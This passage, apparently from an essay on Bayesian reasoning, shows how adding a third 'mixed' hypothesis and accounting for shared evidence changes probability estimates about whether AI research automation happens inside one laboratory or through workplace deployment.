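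Forecasts based on those figures add even less. When Lifland's group and Mowshowitz both become more worried after reading METR's report, they are responding to the same evidence. Independent evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a similar investigation at OpenAI or Google that used different benchmarks.

The calculation also assumes that one of the two pathways is right. But a laboratory might automate AI research in private and then find that its models still have to learn most other jobs by doing them. This mixed account predicts what the person in the example saw, but she gave it no probability because she considered only two hypotheses.

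Suppose she initially gives each of the three accounts a one-third chance. The probabilities below keep the same ratios between the two original pathways. Assume also that the two observations are independent under each account.

| Hypothesis | Chance of private use for research | Chance of learning jobs only through use | Chance of both | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lab | 60% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
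| Platform | 30% | 60% | 18% | 23% |
| Mixed | 60% | 60% | 36% | 46% |

The mixed account, in which part of the process happened in the laboratory and part in workplaces, is now the most likely of the three, though the single-lab pathway is still 1.33 times as likely as the platform pathway. Reporting only the 57 percent from the first calculation would have misleadingly suggested slight support for a takeoff inside one laboratory.

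A mixed account has this advantage only if it makes definite predictions. "Some of each" would fit almost any outcome, so it would not make this one very likely. The version in the table would lose support if a laboratory's new model could do most office jobs well on its first day, or if the companies with the most users began to produce the best AI researchers.
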